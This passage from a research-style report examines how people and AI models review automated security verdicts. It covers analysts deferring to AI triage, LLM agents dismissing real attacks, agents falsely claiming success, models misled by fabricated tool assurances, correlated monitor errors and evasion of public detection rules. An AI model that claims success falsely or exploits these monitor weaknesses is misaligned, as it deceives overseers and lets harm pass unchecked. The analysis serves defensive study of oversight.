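| All emails, deferring to benign verdicts | 97 | 81% | 133 | 32 hours |
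| All emails, not deferring to benign verdicts | 104 | 87% | 313 | 40 hours |

(The times depend on a correction. Bono's table gives the Aware group's time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails and 1.8 for harmless ones, and 50.5 for the full queue. Five malicious and 20 harmless emails at those rates come to 50, so the full-queue figure must be a total in the same unit. Nobody sorts 25 emails with attachments in 50 seconds, so the unit is almost certainly minutes.)

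Bono's argument about time holds up well. Analysts need under four minutes to find each malicious email in the flagged pile. In the other pile they need about two hours for each one, whether or not they defer, and they wrongly flag many harmless emails. For mail that an employee already suspects, a company could reasonably decide to spend the time elsewhere. But the attack on Ireland's health service began with one malicious spreadsheet, and stopping it would have been well worth two hours of an analyst's time.

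Deference is a weaker argument for stopping the review. Analysts who deferred still caught more than half of the attacks that the agent had passed. Deference also results partly from how the product presents its verdicts, so it is equally a reason to change the presentation. A company could mix a small sample of cleared emails into the flagged queue and hide the agent's verdict on every email there. Analysts would then have no verdict to defer to, and attacks would be common enough in the queue to limit the prevalence effect. Analysts would catch few attacks in such a small sample, but the company could use the results to estimate how many the agent was missing.

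The 87% is probably optimistic, because the agent had originally judged the planted false negatives correctly, and emails that actually fool it may be harder for people too. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of the effect. Human reviewers, by majority vote, correctly judged 80.6% of factual claims overall, but only 71.3% of those where an AI checker was least sure of its answer.

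The trial has other weaknesses. All of its results on attacks depend on the same 11 malicious emails, and its author works for the company that sells the agent. The analysts were using the agent for the first time. If it had been right for months, they might check its verdicts less, or they might learn where it goes wrong.

### Deference in other fields

Medical studies have found that reviewers defer to AI both when it misses disease and when it reports disease that isn't there. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times, without AI and then with results from a sham AI program, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. The radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0% on cancers that the program labeled normal. The rate of unnecessary follow-up scans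 rose from 51.4% to 86.0% on healthy lungs that it labeled abnormal. The analysis included only five radiologists, but each served as their own comparison, and both effects were large.

Experience seems to protect people partially against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper divide. After false-positive AI findings, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell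 from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

Other studies found much less deference. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) changed a correct answer to a wrong one because of AI in about 7% of cases, and time pressure didn't make this more frequent. On an identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9% of the time. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that evidence for automation bias is strongest in studies that pay online workers for tasks they know little about, and weak or absent where experts do familiar work.

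Microsoft's trial is an exception to that pattern, since its participants were professionals doing a familiar job and were paid based on performance. The timing of the verdict may explain the difference. The pathologists, the cadets and the public had all given an answer before they saw the AI's, so deferring meant admitting they had changed their minds. Analysts in Microsoft's trial and radiologists in Bernstein's saw the verdict together with the case.

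### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is the best-known remedy for deference. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these techniques reduce deference more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

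This remedy may also lead people to reject good advice, as the cadets and the public often did. Wrongly rejecting the AI's verdict is the safer mistake when it has called an alert benign, but when it has correctly spotted an attack, rejecting the verdict means missing the attack. A cautious rule would escalate an event whenever either the person or the AI flags it as malicious. That would catch more attacks but also bring back many of the false flags that the agent prevented in Microsoft's trial.

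If a team is going to read a case anyway, hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has decided should sacrifice little of the time saving that justified the AI. In Microsoft's trial, most of the saving came from emails nobody read. Analysts who reviewed the whole queue with the agent's help took 50.5 minutes, compared with 56.9 for the control group, and that difference could be due to chance.

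### Warnings and confidence scores

Another approach is to tell reviewers how often the AI is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Participants told that the AI was "20% wrong" followed its bad advice less than those told it was "80% correct", although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But in the third experiment, people who received the warning with the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

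In the same experiments, participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, and some repeated its errors. An analyst who works with a triage agent for long enough might similarly pick up its blind spots, and would then be a less useful check on it even when its verdicts are hidden. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between an AI that gave false positives and one that gave false negatives, which is another reason to be cautious about the one-sided deference in Microsoft's trial.

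Microsoft's instructions used the positive wording, that 95% of benign verdicts were correct. The negative wording, that one benign verdict in twenty missed an attack, might have made analysts more careful, though Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song that found no difference between the two wordings.

A confidence score gives a separate warning for each case. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the verdicts given 70% confidence turn out to be right. Even then, people need to know what to do with the number. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing it next to a threshold based on the costs of the two errors. If *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss, an analyst should escalate when the probability of an attack is at least

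$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalation is 1/11, or about 9%. An alert with a 15% chance of being an attack is probably harmless but should still go to a senior colleague. If the chance is 5%, as it was for the benign verdicts in Microsoft's trial, escalation is justified only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

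Chowdhury and Tanvir report far lower losses with this display, but only in simulation. They assumed that analysts who see an ordinary confidence score escalate at 70% or above, and that analysts who see the new display follow the threshold. They have designed a study with people but haven't run it. In the DeepMind experiments, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, but people who saw its verdict and confidence still did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong.

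Hiding the AI's less certain verdicts is a related idea, but it can increase false negatives, which is a serious drawback for security. A 2025 study of clinicians reports this tradeoff in its title, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can make an automated verdict more persuasive, although it should also help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 evaluators who screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some had no AI, some saw only its recommendations, and some also saw a written explanation. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but that explanations brought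 no improvement and made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 7,706 participants and found that adding an explanation to an AI's output improved task performance only slightly on average. This average may hide opposite effects, because the result seems to depend on how easily people can check the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five experiments with 731 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced deference to the AI only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. Effort also mattered without explanations in an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes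 when correcting them took extra work.

Jain and colleagues at DeepMind tried to keep the useful parts of an explanation and drop the persuasive ones. Their AI checked factual claims by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people. The groups judged 280 claims on which the AI was unsure and correct only 60.5% of the time. Here is how three of the groups did:

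| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only the search results and quotations improved overall accuracy significantly. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The researchers also tested a debate format that showed people two full explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. This removed the excess deference but also the benefit, perhaps because people ignored both sides.

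When the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with judgements from reviewers who saw the quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the reviewers were unaided. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the reviewers with quotations took part later and the pool of reviewers had been improving. In a final round with practised reviewers, combining the AI's verdicts with unaided judgements gave 90.3% accuracy. The quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made reviewers significantly less accurate.

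Two small security studies also favour explanations that people can check. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Accuracy was 65% with confidence scores, 71% with short written reasons, 78% when people could see what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82% with a score and optional reasons. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. Each participant judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation. The study also had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether any of these explanations was better than none.

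In the other study, *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool pointed people to the relevant features of an alert. Overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and accuracy on false positives rose from 0% to 53.8%. The last version participants used gave guidance in several steps, and overall accuracy with it fell back to 65.4%.

This research suggests that people reviewing an AI monitor's alerts should see the suspicious command and the user's request before the monitor's opinion of them. A quotation can settle whether a claim is true, but benign verdicts are harder to support this way because no short extract can show that a transcript of several thousand lines contains nothing harmful. A monitor that missed the harmful line also won't quote it. For benign verdicts, a fresh look at part of the transcript is probably better than any explanation.

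### Feedback

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that people and AI together outperformed either alone mainly when the people received such feedback. According to the paper, this finding comes from comparing different studies, and nobody has yet shown that feedback causes the improvement by varying it directly.

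SOC analysts rarely get this feedback, particularly on alerts they close. One way to provide it is to stage attacks and tell the analyst the right answer soon afterwards. Staging attacks also makes them more common in the queue, which may improve detection. *A Controlled Experiment* cites a study by Dutt and colleagues in which people trained on a set of alerts containing 52% attacks later caught more attacks, with fewer false alarms, than people trained on a set containing 12%. The staged attacks would have to include some that the AI has wrongly called benign, since those are the errors that the agent most often caused Microsoft's analysts to miss.

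## Experiments on AI models as reviewers

Since people defer to automated verdicts, a company might have a second model check those verdicts instead of a person. Models are also easier to experiment on than analysts, because a researcher can give a model the same case hundreds of times and change a single sentence of the evidence. But the results date quickly. Many of these experiments used small models or ones from 2025 or earlier, and those that compared several models often found large differences between them.

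### One vague alert, with and without an investigation

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested four models on an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". They invented the alert but took the logs from a public dataset. One set of logs covered half an hour of an attack on a web server, in which the intruder scanned the server and guessed passwords. The other covered a quiet half-hour on the same server.

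In the simpler test, each model received the alert and a short summary of the network logs, with event counts and the most frequent alert types and addresses. No model classified the attack as malicious in any of its 100 attempts.

The researchers then had the same models investigate in fixed steps. The model chose up to four ready-made database queries, could write one of its own, and picked keywords to search for in the text logs. A program ran the searches. The model summarised the results and gave a verdict in two further calls, and it could ask for one more round of searching. This table gives the number of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts in each set of 100 runs:

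| Model | Attack, summary only | Attack, investigated | Quiet period, investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

When the models were given only the summary, about two thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain", but the paper describes the failures in this test as attacks that the models classified as benign. That is true of Gemma, which called everything benign. "Uncertain" is a reasonable answer from a model that wasn't given the login records, and in a SOC it would send the alert to an analyst.

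Investigation raised the detection rate to an average of 93%, and only 7 of the 400 runs on the attack ended in a benign verdict. But GPT-5-mini gave an uncertain verdict on the quiet period every time, so a team that passes uncertain alerts to people would save no work by using it.

The 100 runs also repeat one attack and one quiet period, so they show how consistently a model handles those two cases but provide little evidence about others. The investigation prompt even listed repeated login failures as something to look for, and the logs contained 286 of them for one account.

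### How agents dismiss real attacks

In a larger test, agents could search a working SIEM. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs through the system and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. Each agent started from one alert and decided what else to look up before dismissing or escalating it.

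All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five different methods. The simplest method was to run up to three searches and then answer. Of the other four, one searched step by step, one took a majority vote over three investigations, one criticised its own draft verdict, and one wrote and answered questions to check its draft verdict. The simplest method did best, but it still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The method that wrote its own questions missed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text as the simplest.

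Agents often mistakenly treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. An empty result may only mean the agent searched for the wrong address or hour. The step-by-step agent dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search found something, and 99% when none did. Across the five methods, agents dismissed an alert 1,148 times after finding no records, and in 211 of those cases (18%) the alert was part of the attack. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed this way was about as likely to be part of the attack as one picked at random.

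Reviewing their own verdicts made the agents worse. The self-critical agent changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. The agent with checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong, mostly by dismissing attacks it had already caught. Most of the self-critical agent's reversals came without any new evidence. The agents also didn't look harder before closing an alert, although nobody may look at a closed alert again. Four of the five methods had found fewer records before a dismissal than before an escalation.

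Tsegai and colleagues then designed a new agent to avoid these failures. One model investigates the alert and proposes a verdict, another criticises the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a judge model makes the decision. The judge needs more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This agent missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It cost about 11 cents an alert, close to the 10 cents assumed earlier for AI review.

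The critic and the judge seem to have contributed little to catching attacks. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times in the main test, each time clearing a harmless alert. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone caught 50, as many as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the text. The larger change was in how often searches came back empty, which happened in only 10 of the new agent's 225 attack investigations, compared with between 97 and 208 for the older methods.

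The benchmark is also easier than its size suggests. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a script that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten every agent in the study. The agents could not have known this, but the researchers had adjusted the new agent's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Better evidence for the redesign is from a different scenario, where the new agent, with the same instructions, caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

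The choice of model still mattered a lot. With the same design and the same 54 attack alerts, Qwen3.5 9B caught 93% and Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large, caught 9%.

### When an agent wrongly reports success

A monitor may also have to judge whether an agent did what it reported doing. Advani (2026) studied false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. False success is when an agent claims to have completed a task but hasn't, such as when it tells a customer that a refund has gone through and the database contains no refund. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. A program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those cases the closing message claimed success.

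Five models then judged a sample of the transcripts under several different prompts. The best combination of model and prompt had an AUC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the models a full specification of the task didn't help. A simple classifier trained on the words and word pairs in transcripts reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data.

Advani also compared the trained detector with the judges, assuming people can read only the most suspicious 10% of conversations. The detector finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%, but the detector's precision is lower (50% versus 58%).

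These four figures can't all come from the same mix of conversations. If two systems flag the same share of the same set, the one that finds more than five times as many false successes must also have more than five times the precision. The figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set and about 45% of the judge's, which fits Advani's description of the data. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the conversations would find only 22% of the false successes.

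Applying the judge's error rates to the detector's mix of cases roughly corrects the comparison. The judge would then find about 16% of the false successes, with a precision of about 11%. The detector would still find a much larger share, and its precision would be much better than the judge's instead of slightly worse.

The judges seem to have relied heavily on how a conversation ended. Among failed conversations, they rated those with a confident closing message as more complete than those where the agent admitted failure. Hiding the closing message raised the five judges' average AUC from 0.53 to 0.56. This somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to withhold an agent's messages from its reviewer, but the judges still did little better than chance.

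The trained detector might have simply learned the labelling rule, because Advani identified false successes partly by phrases such as "has been processed". However, hiding the 30 most informative words barely changed its score, and it also beat the judges on a set of coding-agent tasks whose labels came from database records. The detector transferred poorly between kinds of work, so a company would need labelled examples of its own. Its AUC was about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

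An independent check on the outcome may work better than either kind of reader. In telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could test whether the fix had worked, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks. The telephone tasks differed in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

### False assurances from a tool

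Reviewing models often receive the output of another tool, which may be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measures how models respond when it is. The study used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair contains a function with a known security flaw and the same function after programmers fixed it. A good auditor should call the flawed version vulnerable and the fixed version safe.

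For each function, the researchers' analysis program wrote notes about risky operations, such as reading from an array at a position an outsider might control. A note could be an assurance that a check protects the operation or an alarm that a check is missing. The researchers then had models audit the same function with no notes, with all the true notes, with only the true notes about the code that the fix touched, or with only the true notes about other code.

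The remaining audits used fabricated notes. For a flawed function, Liu and Gao replaced the alarms with false assurances. One described line 12 as a check against negative numbers, but line 12 only ended the function. For a fixed function, they added a false alarm that a check was missing. A careful reader could refute either kind of note from the code alone. To isolate the effect of false information, they compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

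True notes raised accuracy by only two points. False assurances did more harm than false alarms, which never lowered accuracy significantly. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The largest such drop among the eleven model configurations was 19 points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. With false alarms, deepseek-chat cleared 79% of the fixed functions, compared with 67% with true notes.

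The models' written answers suggest a reason. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. It typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question and finding the check, whereas after an assurance it more often repeated the assurance and moved on to other code.

Accuracy can hide this pattern, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifts verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes, and took the difference:

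$$A = \big[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{true notes})\big]$$

The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers fixed ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, *A* would be zero. The researchers devised the measure after seeing results from four configurations, then committed to a prediction before testing seven new models. *A* averaged 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances made "safe" verdicts about 11 points more common, while false alarms made "vulnerable" verdicts about 6 points *less* common.

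When a prompt asked deepseek-chat only to check the claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the true alarms, compared with 2% of the true assurances, so some of its apparent care with alarms was probably a general tendency to reject them.

### Instructions and separate checks

Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably improve detection. When Liu and Gao presented assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, but on a fresh set of pairs it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each claim didn't help either, even though the line contradicted the claim.

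It worked better to check each claim in a separate call and then give the auditing model both the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and it did not hurt performance when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was 6 points and not significant. In an earlier comparison, removing the contradicted claims without mentioning them helped about half as much as listing them.

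Some of the 12 points may come from how the researchers built the test. When deepseek-chat had true notes and no separate check, it found about 60% of the same flawed functions, which is fewer than it found with false notes that had been refuted. Every false assurance concerned an operation near the flaw, so the auditor could tell where to look from the list of contradicted claims. A real tool's mistakes could be anywhere in the code, so refuting them would give fewer hints.

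An AI monitor can face the same problem. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, and an earlier tool output reports that a backup exists. These results suggest that a separate call should look for the backup, and that the monitor should see what it finds before ruling on the deletion. A warning in the monitor's prompt that tool outputs can be wrong is probably not enough by itself.

### Whether models and people err for the same reason

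Analysts in Microsoft's trial also deferred mainly to wrong benign verdicts. Liu and Gao compare their models' behaviour with human automation bias but don't claim to have shown a common cause. The resemblance could be a coincidence.

The evidence about human reviewers in this comparison is uncertain, because Microsoft's results don't rule out substantial deference to malicious verdicts and radiologists deferred in both directions. The tasks also differed. The analysts saw a verdict on a whole email, while the models saw claims about particular operations and had to reach the final verdict themselves.

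Even if both patterns are real, they could have different causes. The order of the queue may have made the analysts less watchful by the time they reached the benign verdicts, whereas the models audited each function separately. Developers train models to be agreeable, which may make the models accept a statement that reduces their work. The audit prompt also told the models to act as security experts, which may have made alarms stand out to them.

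The likeness may instead come from the task. A reviewer can refute a false alarm about code by finding one check, but refuting a false assurance requires establishing that no check exists anywhere relevant, which is harder for a person or a model. Deepseek-chat's separate checks partly fit this explanation. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, it refuted every false claim for 48 of the fixed functions but for only 36 of the flawed ones.

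The right remedy depends on the cause. Rearranging the queue might help people but do nothing for a model, while a separate search for the missing check could help both. In the meantime, a company that has a person review a model's verdicts shouldn't assume that one will catch what the other misses, because a false claim that something is benign could get past both.

### Models that review their own work

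Some coding tools have the same model write a change and then review it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the review more lenient. They had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk and varied where the action appeared. In the neutral version, the user's message contained the action and started a new conversation. In the others, the action appeared as the model's own output, either earlier in the conversation or in the same response.

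Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own work. In a new conversation, a model's ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in a follow-up turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Ratings rose mainly for incorrect code. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve unsafe code that followed planted instructions when it reviewed the code as its own work.

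Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A model's bias toward its own work was strongest when it had produced the action in that conversation, and much weaker when another model's work was inserted in the same place. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will catch its own mistakes. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

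Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy that avoids this particular bias even when the reviewer is the same model. The separate reviewer agent in Codex already works this way, unlike Tsegai and colleagues' self-reviewing agents, which spoiled far more verdicts than they corrected. However, a new conversation doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked when it made the mistake.

### Different models, same mistakes

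Using a different model as the reviewer may not fully solve that, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly on one public leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

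After allowing for accuracy and other features, having the same developer raised two models' agreement rate by only about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. The most accurate models shared the most errors, even across companies. A monitor from a rival developer may therefore be less independent than its buyer expects.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The researchers also had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

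One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). This could have happened without the judge recognising the answers as a related model's. If two models would give the same wrong answer to a question, each will mark the other's answer as correct.

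These studies mostly concern exam questions, and their agreement rates don't transfer directly to monitoring. When a monitor can only flag or pass an action, two monitors that are both wrong about an action always give the same verdict. The relevant measure for monitoring is how often the second monitor is wrong on the same actions as the first.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine judge models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* their average correlation:

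$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and two are equivalent to 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one question. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

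A panel may still be a sensible hedge, because a company wouldn't know in advance which judge would be best, and a different model did best on each of those two sets. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people disagreed widely on many questions.

### What a second monitor adds

The effect on a monitor is easy to calculate. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of harmful actions and their misses have correlation *φ*, the chance that one misses an action the other has missed is

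$$P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses}) = m + \varphi(1-m)$$

In the earlier example, a monitor caught 80% of 20 harmful actions a day and raised about 5,000 false alerts. Suppose the company adds another monitor with the same error rates. The table uses the lowest, average and highest correlations that Kohli found between two judges, and applies them to misses and false alerts alike:

| Correlation of errors | Share of harm that at least one monitor flags | Extra harmful actions caught per day | False alerts per day that both monitors raise |
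|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 96% | 3.2 | 25 |
| 0.16 | 93% | 2.7 | about 800 |
| 0.39 | 90% | 2.0 | about 2,000 |
| 0.60 | 86% | 1.3 | about 3,000 |

If the company investigates whatever either monitor flags, a correlation of 0.39 removes 39% of the extra detections and 39% of the extra false alerts that the second monitor would otherwise add. The number of false alerts per extra detection therefore stays the same.

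Correlation is more harmful if the company acts only when both monitors agree. Requiring agreement would cut the 5,000 false alerts to 25 if the monitors were independent, but only to about 2,000 at a correlation of 0.39.

These correlations are only illustrative for monitoring. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the questions, while this monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 200. The correlation between such rare errors could be quite different.

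Tsegai and colleagues' results allow a comparison with security triage, although all five of their methods used the same model. Of the 225 attack alerts, 26 got past all five methods, when about nine would have if the methods' misses had been independent. Still, at least one method caught each of the other 199, while the best single method caught 134. Escalating every alert that any method flagged would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts.

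Before buying a second monitor, a company can measure how much the two monitors' misses overlap by running both on stored transcripts of known harmful actions and counting how many of the first one's misses the second one catches. This takes many transcripts. If the first monitor misses 20% of them, 150 transcripts would yield only about 30 misses, barely enough to distinguish a second monitor that catches half of those misses from one that catches 80%.

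## Tests of detectors against opponents who adapt

Testing a monitor on stored transcripts measures how well it catches the kinds of harmful actions that have already happened. An opponent who can observe the monitor, or guess what it looks for, will do something else. Accuracy on past attacks therefore tends to overstate accuracy against anyone who adapts.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of recorded attacks in a test. An intruder without a copy of the detector who tries one such attack gets past it 10% of the time. An intruder with a private copy can test ten variants on it and use one that gets through. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each variant, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and with twenty variants it is 88%. The real figures would be lower because variants of the same attack resemble each other, but the same detector can still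 do much worse against this intruder than it did in the test.

Rehearsing on the victim's own network is riskier for the attacker, because the first attempt has a 90% chance of raising an alert. An alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and the attacker in Ireland's health service set off several and carried on.

### Evading public detection rules

Anyone can download the Sigma rules and practice evading them. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how much this helps an intruder. They tested the 292 rules for detecting suspicious program launches on Windows, the most common kind of rule in the repository in February 2021. For each rule, they tried to perform the action it describes on a test machine, then to get the same result without triggering an alert.

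They evaded 110 rules completely (38%) and 19 partly (7%). They suspected that another 51 were evadable but couldn't confirm it, often because they lacked the software involved. If they were right about all 51, 62% of the rules would be at least partly evadable. Another 12 rules were broken and failed to detect what their writers intended.

The evasions took little effort, and an intruder could evade a rule by accident if they carried out an attack slightly differently from the rule writer's example. Nobody has reliable figures on how often deliberate or accidental evasion happens. Uetz and colleagues produced the evasions on test machines and used an enterprise network only for records of harmless activity, although Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U describe the evasions as having worked in a live enterprise network.

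No practical rule can list every variation, so rewriting the rules would not solve the problem. The researchers instead built a second detector, AMIDES, that runs alongside the rules. It compares each new event with the text of the rules and with the network's past harmless events, and raises an alert if the event looks more like the rules. The alert lists the ten rules that the intruder most likely evaded. For 95% of the evasions AMIDES caught, the list included the evaded rule.

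The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two weeks of events plus 512 evasions. It caught 358 of the evasions (70%) and raised no false alerts on 74 million harmless events. A lower threshold would have caught 26 more evasions (75% in total), but only about one alert in ten would have been true, which implies about 3,500 false alerts.

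The harmless events were probably easier to classify than most. They came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and a few related applications, with only 266 different program names in four weeks. A network of developers' laptops would be much more varied.

The researchers also designed the evasions to get past the rules, not AMIDES, so the 70% doesn't measure how well AMIDES detects attackers who adapt to it. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could target AMIDES too. They think this would be difficult because attackers "only have one shot to avoid detection", and they leave the question to later work. Their argument has some merit because, although the program is public, what it flags depends on each network's own history, which an outsider doesn't have.

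### Exclusions that an intruder can satisfy

An intruder can also look for cases where a rule is meant not to raise an alert. Anyone can read the exclusions that have built up in the Sigma rules. Of the 5,336 excluded file paths that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U ranked, a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1%, and another 33.0% require permission to write to a protected part of the system.

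Most of the easily satisfied exclusions cover only one named file, so each gives an intruder a narrow opening in one rule. But 40% of the protected exclusions cover whole folders or similarly broad patterns, and an intruder who already has administrator rights could use everything they cover.

The study observed no attackers, but these openings would be easy to exploit. They can also be easy to close. In one revision, a maintainer tightened three of five loosely written exclusions and removed the other two.

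### The dispute over learned detectors

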